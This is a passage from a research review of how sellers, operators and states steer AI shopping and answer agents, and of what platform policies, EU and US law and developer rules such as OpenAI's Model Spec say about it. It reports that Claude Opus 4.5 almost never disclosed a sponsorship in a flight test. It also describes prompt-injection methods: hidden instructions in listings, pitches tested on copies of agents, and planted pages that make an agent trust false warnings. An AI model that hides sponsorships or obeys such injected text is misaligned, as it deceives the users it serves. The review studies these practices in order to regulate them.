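Comparing a model with an earlier version has a different problem, because any update changes many things at once. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's choices shifted substantially from some products to others. Its position preference also switched from the bottom row of the page to the top row.

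A model can change during an experiment without announcement. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 language model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of possible next tokens and looked for lasting shifts. At one provider, Fireworks, they found about 2.2 changes per service per year. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a version that needs only the model's output. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model can alter the answer.

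Such a check can show that the model has changed, but not why. As a precaution, investigators can alternate between the two arms instead of finishing one before starting the other, so that any change affects both about equally.

Some preferences appear too rarely for an ordinary comparison to detect. If a model raises a brand's top-2 rate by 50 points, but only for one request in 1,000, the brand's overall rate rises by 0.05 points. Detecting that increase would take nearly 13 million runs per arm. An investigator who guessed the right circumstances would need fewer than 20 runs per arm, which is why Lamerton and Roger's comparison of politicians worked only when the auditor also knew the situation.

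### Cause and intent

Even a perfect comparison shows only what caused a change, not where that cause came from. In the laptop example, removing the saved note lowers brand A's rate by 11 points whether the user wrote the note after years of satisfaction or a button on the company's blog planted it. The agent is doing its job when it follows a note the user wrote, but a note the company planted is an injected preference.

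xAI blamed employees for two changes to Grok's system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention a third, in 2025, that the company blamed on a bad update. Running Grok with and without the altered text could show that the text caused the answers in all three cases, but not whether the change was sabotage or a mistake.

Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a log of who edited the prompt, a contract with a sponsor, or a seller's records of testing descriptions against a shopping agent. The text itself can help a little. A sentence that raises an item's rank with several agents but gives human readers no useful information is more suspicious than a stated battery life that also raises the rank. But the seller may have copied the sentence from a successful competitor without knowing why it worked.

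## What laws and platform rules count as illegitimate steering

If a true statement about a watch's battery life and a hidden instruction raised the watch's ranking equally, a controlled comparison would measure the same effect for both. Whether the seller did anything wrong depends on which kinds of influence the rules allow, and lawmakers, platforms and developers have set different rules.

### Four possible tests

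The simplest test is whether the text is false. Enforcers can apply it without knowing how an agent works. But it misses hidden commands, which are neither true nor false, and payments that the assistant never mentions.

A concealment test covers both, because influence fails it if someone hid either the influence or the person behind it from users. However, most listings now reach users only through an agent's summary, so users miss a lot of text that no one hid.

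Davidson and colleagues suggest a different distinction, between advertising that makes claims a reader can assess and reject and advertising that bypasses the reader's judgment by exploiting how the reader processes information. Their examples of bypassing people's judgment include priming and artificial scarcity. They admit that the boundary isn't always clear, and agents blur it further because a seller can test its pitch on an almost exact copy of the agent. Suppose a seller finds that an agent gives far too much weight to warranties, and moves a real warranty to the first line. The warranty is legitimate evidence, but the seller is also exploiting the agent's bias.

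The last test is whether the steering harms the user's interests. This covers what users care about most, but a seller who cheats on behalf of the best product would pass. Ordinary bias would also count as an offence, and lost sales by rivals would be left out.

| Case | False | Concealed | Bypasses the agent's judgment | Harms the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest listing, reworded by repeated testing | No | No | Unclear | Only if a worse product wins |
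| Hidden instruction in a listing | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Only if a worse product wins |
| Sponsor that the operator doesn't disclose | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, if the agent has orders to favour the sponsor | Often, through a higher price |
| True "free from blizyester" claim with planted warnings | The claim is true but the warnings are false | Yes, the source of the warnings | No, but the evidence is fake | Only if a worse product wins |

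The blizyester case is a reason to judge a scheme as a whole instead of sentence by sentence. Listings that are honest but optimised are the hardest to classify. Bagga and colleagues' optimiser ended up recommending concrete attributes and an easily scanned layout, and banning such changes would penalise sellers for writing clearly. A workable compromise might allow any wording that buyers can see, as long as its claims are true and relevant to them, though sellers could still exploit some quirks in how agents choose.

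### What 15 platforms forbid

Davidson and colleagues surveyed the listing policies of 15 platforms, five in each of three sectors. They had Claude Opus 4.8 look for four kinds of rule, and two of the researchers spot-checked its labels against the policies. The table shows how many platforms had each rule.

| Rule for people who write listings | Online shops | Job boards | Holiday rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
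| Describe your own offer truthfully | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Don't make false or denigrating claims about competitors | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't manipulate how the platform's search ranks you | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Don't manipulate an AI agent that reads the listing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Search ranking rules come closest to protecting agents. They target tricks such as hidden text and keyword stuffing, so they might cover an instruction in white text, but they don't cover the blizyester claim, which is visible and true. The researchers chose platforms partly because their policies were easy to verify, so the counts may not represent the whole market.

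The researchers propose an "instruction integrity" clause that would forbid content built to steer an AI system that processes the listing. The clause would cover direct instructions and text designed to make an agent look up and trust outside material that the seller expects it to find.

The main argument for the clause is that it makes the seller responsible. Without such a rule, the only remedy is to make agents harder to fool. Davidson and colleagues accept that platforms can't afford to check what every listing might lead an agent to search for. They argue that a rule still defines the offence, and that occasional spot checks could be a cheap deterrent.

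Whether spot checks deter anyone depends on the penalty. Let c be the share of listings that a platform checks, d the share of violations that a check catches, and F the cost of the penalty to the seller. A seller who cares only about money will obey if

c × d × F > profit from cheating.

If a platform checks 2% of listings and catches half the violations in those it checks, it needs a penalty of over $100,000 to deter a seller who would gain $1,000 by breaking the rules. Losing an account could cost an established seller that much, but a seller who opens a new account for each product would lose little.

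The clause is also worded too broadly. Taken literally, its ban on content built to "steer" an agent covers every seller who rewrites a description to rank higher, even those who only add useful facts. The clause also binds only the seller. If the warnings about an ingredient are on other people's websites, the platform has to link them to the seller, because an honest company advertising that its product is free of a newly discovered hazard would look much the same.

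A direct command to an agent is enough to show steering. To show subtler steering, a platform would need a controlled comparison and evidence of intent, such as payments for the web pages.

### Search engines and AI answers

Search engines have acted against AI steering sooner than shops have. Google now defines spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to May 15, 2026, and notes that it extends existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

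Google's rules already forbid hidden text, mass-produced pages of little value, and republishing other sites' feeds without adding anything. They also forbid running several sites to disguise how much content one publisher produces. Many of these practices resemble the Pravda network's methods. Google can demote offending sites or remove them from its results, and it reserves the right to act against tricks its rules don't list.

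Microsoft's guidelines for websites on its Bing search engine specifically mention prompt injection. In an earlier version, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, Microsoft threatened to demote or delist websites that tried it on Bing's language models. Search Engine Journal reports that a rewrite in February 2026 expanded the warning into a full section on AI manipulation. Bing's rule against keyword stuffing now also covers artificial language meant to trigger citations or AI responses.

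The same guidelines accept generative engine optimisation by name. They advise publishers to state facts directly, use consistent names and put essential information near the top of the page. Bing therefore permits honest optimisation and forbids hidden instructions, but it has to judge for itself when helpful wording becomes artificial.

A search company can enforce its rules with less evidence than a court would need. Google's rule on mass-produced pages depends on the pages' main purpose, but Google can infer that purpose from the pages themselves and act on its own judgment. These policies protect the companies' own search products, so they help another company's assistant only if it relies on those search results.

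### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. Four conditions have to hold together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
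- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm condition excludes a lot of commercial steering. Steering a user to a somewhat more expensive flight is unlikely to count as significant harm, but steering them to a payday loan that traps them in debt might, since the Act's recitals include serious effects on financial interests. Under the recitals, common and lawful advertising practices are also not in themselves harmful manipulation.

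Srivastav and colleagues describe mental health apps that promoted drugs without telling users that this was advertising. These cases did not necessarily violate the Act, though the paper calls them direct violations. A missing disclosure does not prove that the advertisement distorted anyone's decision or caused significant harm. The reports also date from 2023, before the ban applied.

The ban covers those who supply or use an AI system, so it applies more clearly to an operator that tells its chatbot to push loans than to a seller whose listing is read by someone else's agent. An enforcer would need the system prompt, evidence that it changed users' choices, and evidence of the harm. Rerunning the model without the instruction shows only that the advice changed. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closer to what the law requires because it measured what people chose.

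Srivastav and colleagues argue that bans on manipulative AI will remain hard to enforce while detectors produce so many false alarms. The false alarms matter most for finding cases, because an authority with a reason to investigate can demand prompts and contracts instead of inferring manipulation from the AI's answers.

EU consumer law is easier to apply to an undisclosed sponsor. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists showing consumers search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking as a practice that is unfair in all circumstances. Its definition of ranking is plausibly broad enough to cover a chatbot's recommendations. The enforcer needs evidence of the payment and the missing disclosure, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed or chose differently.

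Political steering falls under EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors, and messages designed to influence a vote or a law, normally when somebody pays for them or they form part of a campaign. They must carry a label that identifies them as political advertising and names the sponsor, and a notice must give further details, such as the amount paid. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertising in the three months before an election or referendum.

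A party that secretly paid an operator to describe its policies warmly would probably break these rules. If a model favoured the party because of its training, there would be no breach, since nobody sponsored the message. Enforcers therefore have to identify the sponsor through bank records and correspondence. When a state plants pages through its own media and front organisations, European investigators may be able to obtain little of this evidence.

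### American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and a literally true claim can be deceptive if it creates a false impression.

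"Free from blizyester" could therefore get a seller into legal trouble even though it satisfies the platforms' rules, because it suggests that rival products contain something dangerous. The legal test concerns consumers, so if only an agent read the claim, the FTC would have to argue that the claim misled the buyer through the agent's recommendation. It would want the listing, the planted pages, evidence tying the seller to those pages, and a comparison showing that the pages changed the agent's advice. Competitors can also sue over false or misleading advertising under the Lanham Act, but they have to show that it injured them.

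Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC has long treated undisclosed advertising that looks like independent advice as potentially deceptive. A sponsorship contract, the system prompt and a set of unlabelled recommendations would together make a strong case for deception. Section 5 doesn't apply to a false story about a Senate candidate, because it covers commerce and the US Constitution strongly protects political speech.

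The federal government also sets conditions on the models it buys. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right.

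The word "intentionally" in the order separates an injected preference from an ordinary bias, so a lopsided score on a political test would not prove a violation. To prove intent, an agency would need training records, instructions to the people or models that graded answers, or the system prompt. Under December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, vendors can meet the minimum requirements with less, mainly usage policies, documentation about the model, and a way for users to report bad answers. A vendor with a secret loyalty in its model could supply all of these. The order applies only to federal purchases, not to what the same company sells to the public.

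### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public set of rules for its models' behaviour, forbids a model to steer users toward its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. It also gives no authority to instructions in text returned by tools, so a model that obeys a command in a listing is making an error.

The rule limits operators, the companies that build on OpenAI's models, less because a sponsor's agenda isn't the model's own. Operators can change the model's default of objectivity. They can also keep their instructions confidential, in which case the model should normally refuse to reveal them but not lie about them. A traveller who asks a booking assistant whether it has been told to favour an airline might therefore get no answer.

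OpenAI accepts stricter limits for ChatGPT. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company commits never to use ChatGPT's system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI left the Spec's "red lines" unchanged, including a ban on using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and made manipulation by third parties a separate category of risk. Objectivity remains a strong default. In *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly request a viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what they would like.

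Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses something close to the concealment test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Operators may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against its users, and Anthropic's own interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice. Models don't always follow such rules. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed the sponsorship in Wu and colleagues' flight test.

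A slanted answer is weak evidence that a developer broke its promise, because training often fails to make a model follow the published rules. OpenAI acknowledges this about its own models. A system message, a training objective or an internal discussion of revenue would be stronger evidence, but the company controls all of these. The FTC has often treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. It could try the same argument here, and it has the power to demand those records.
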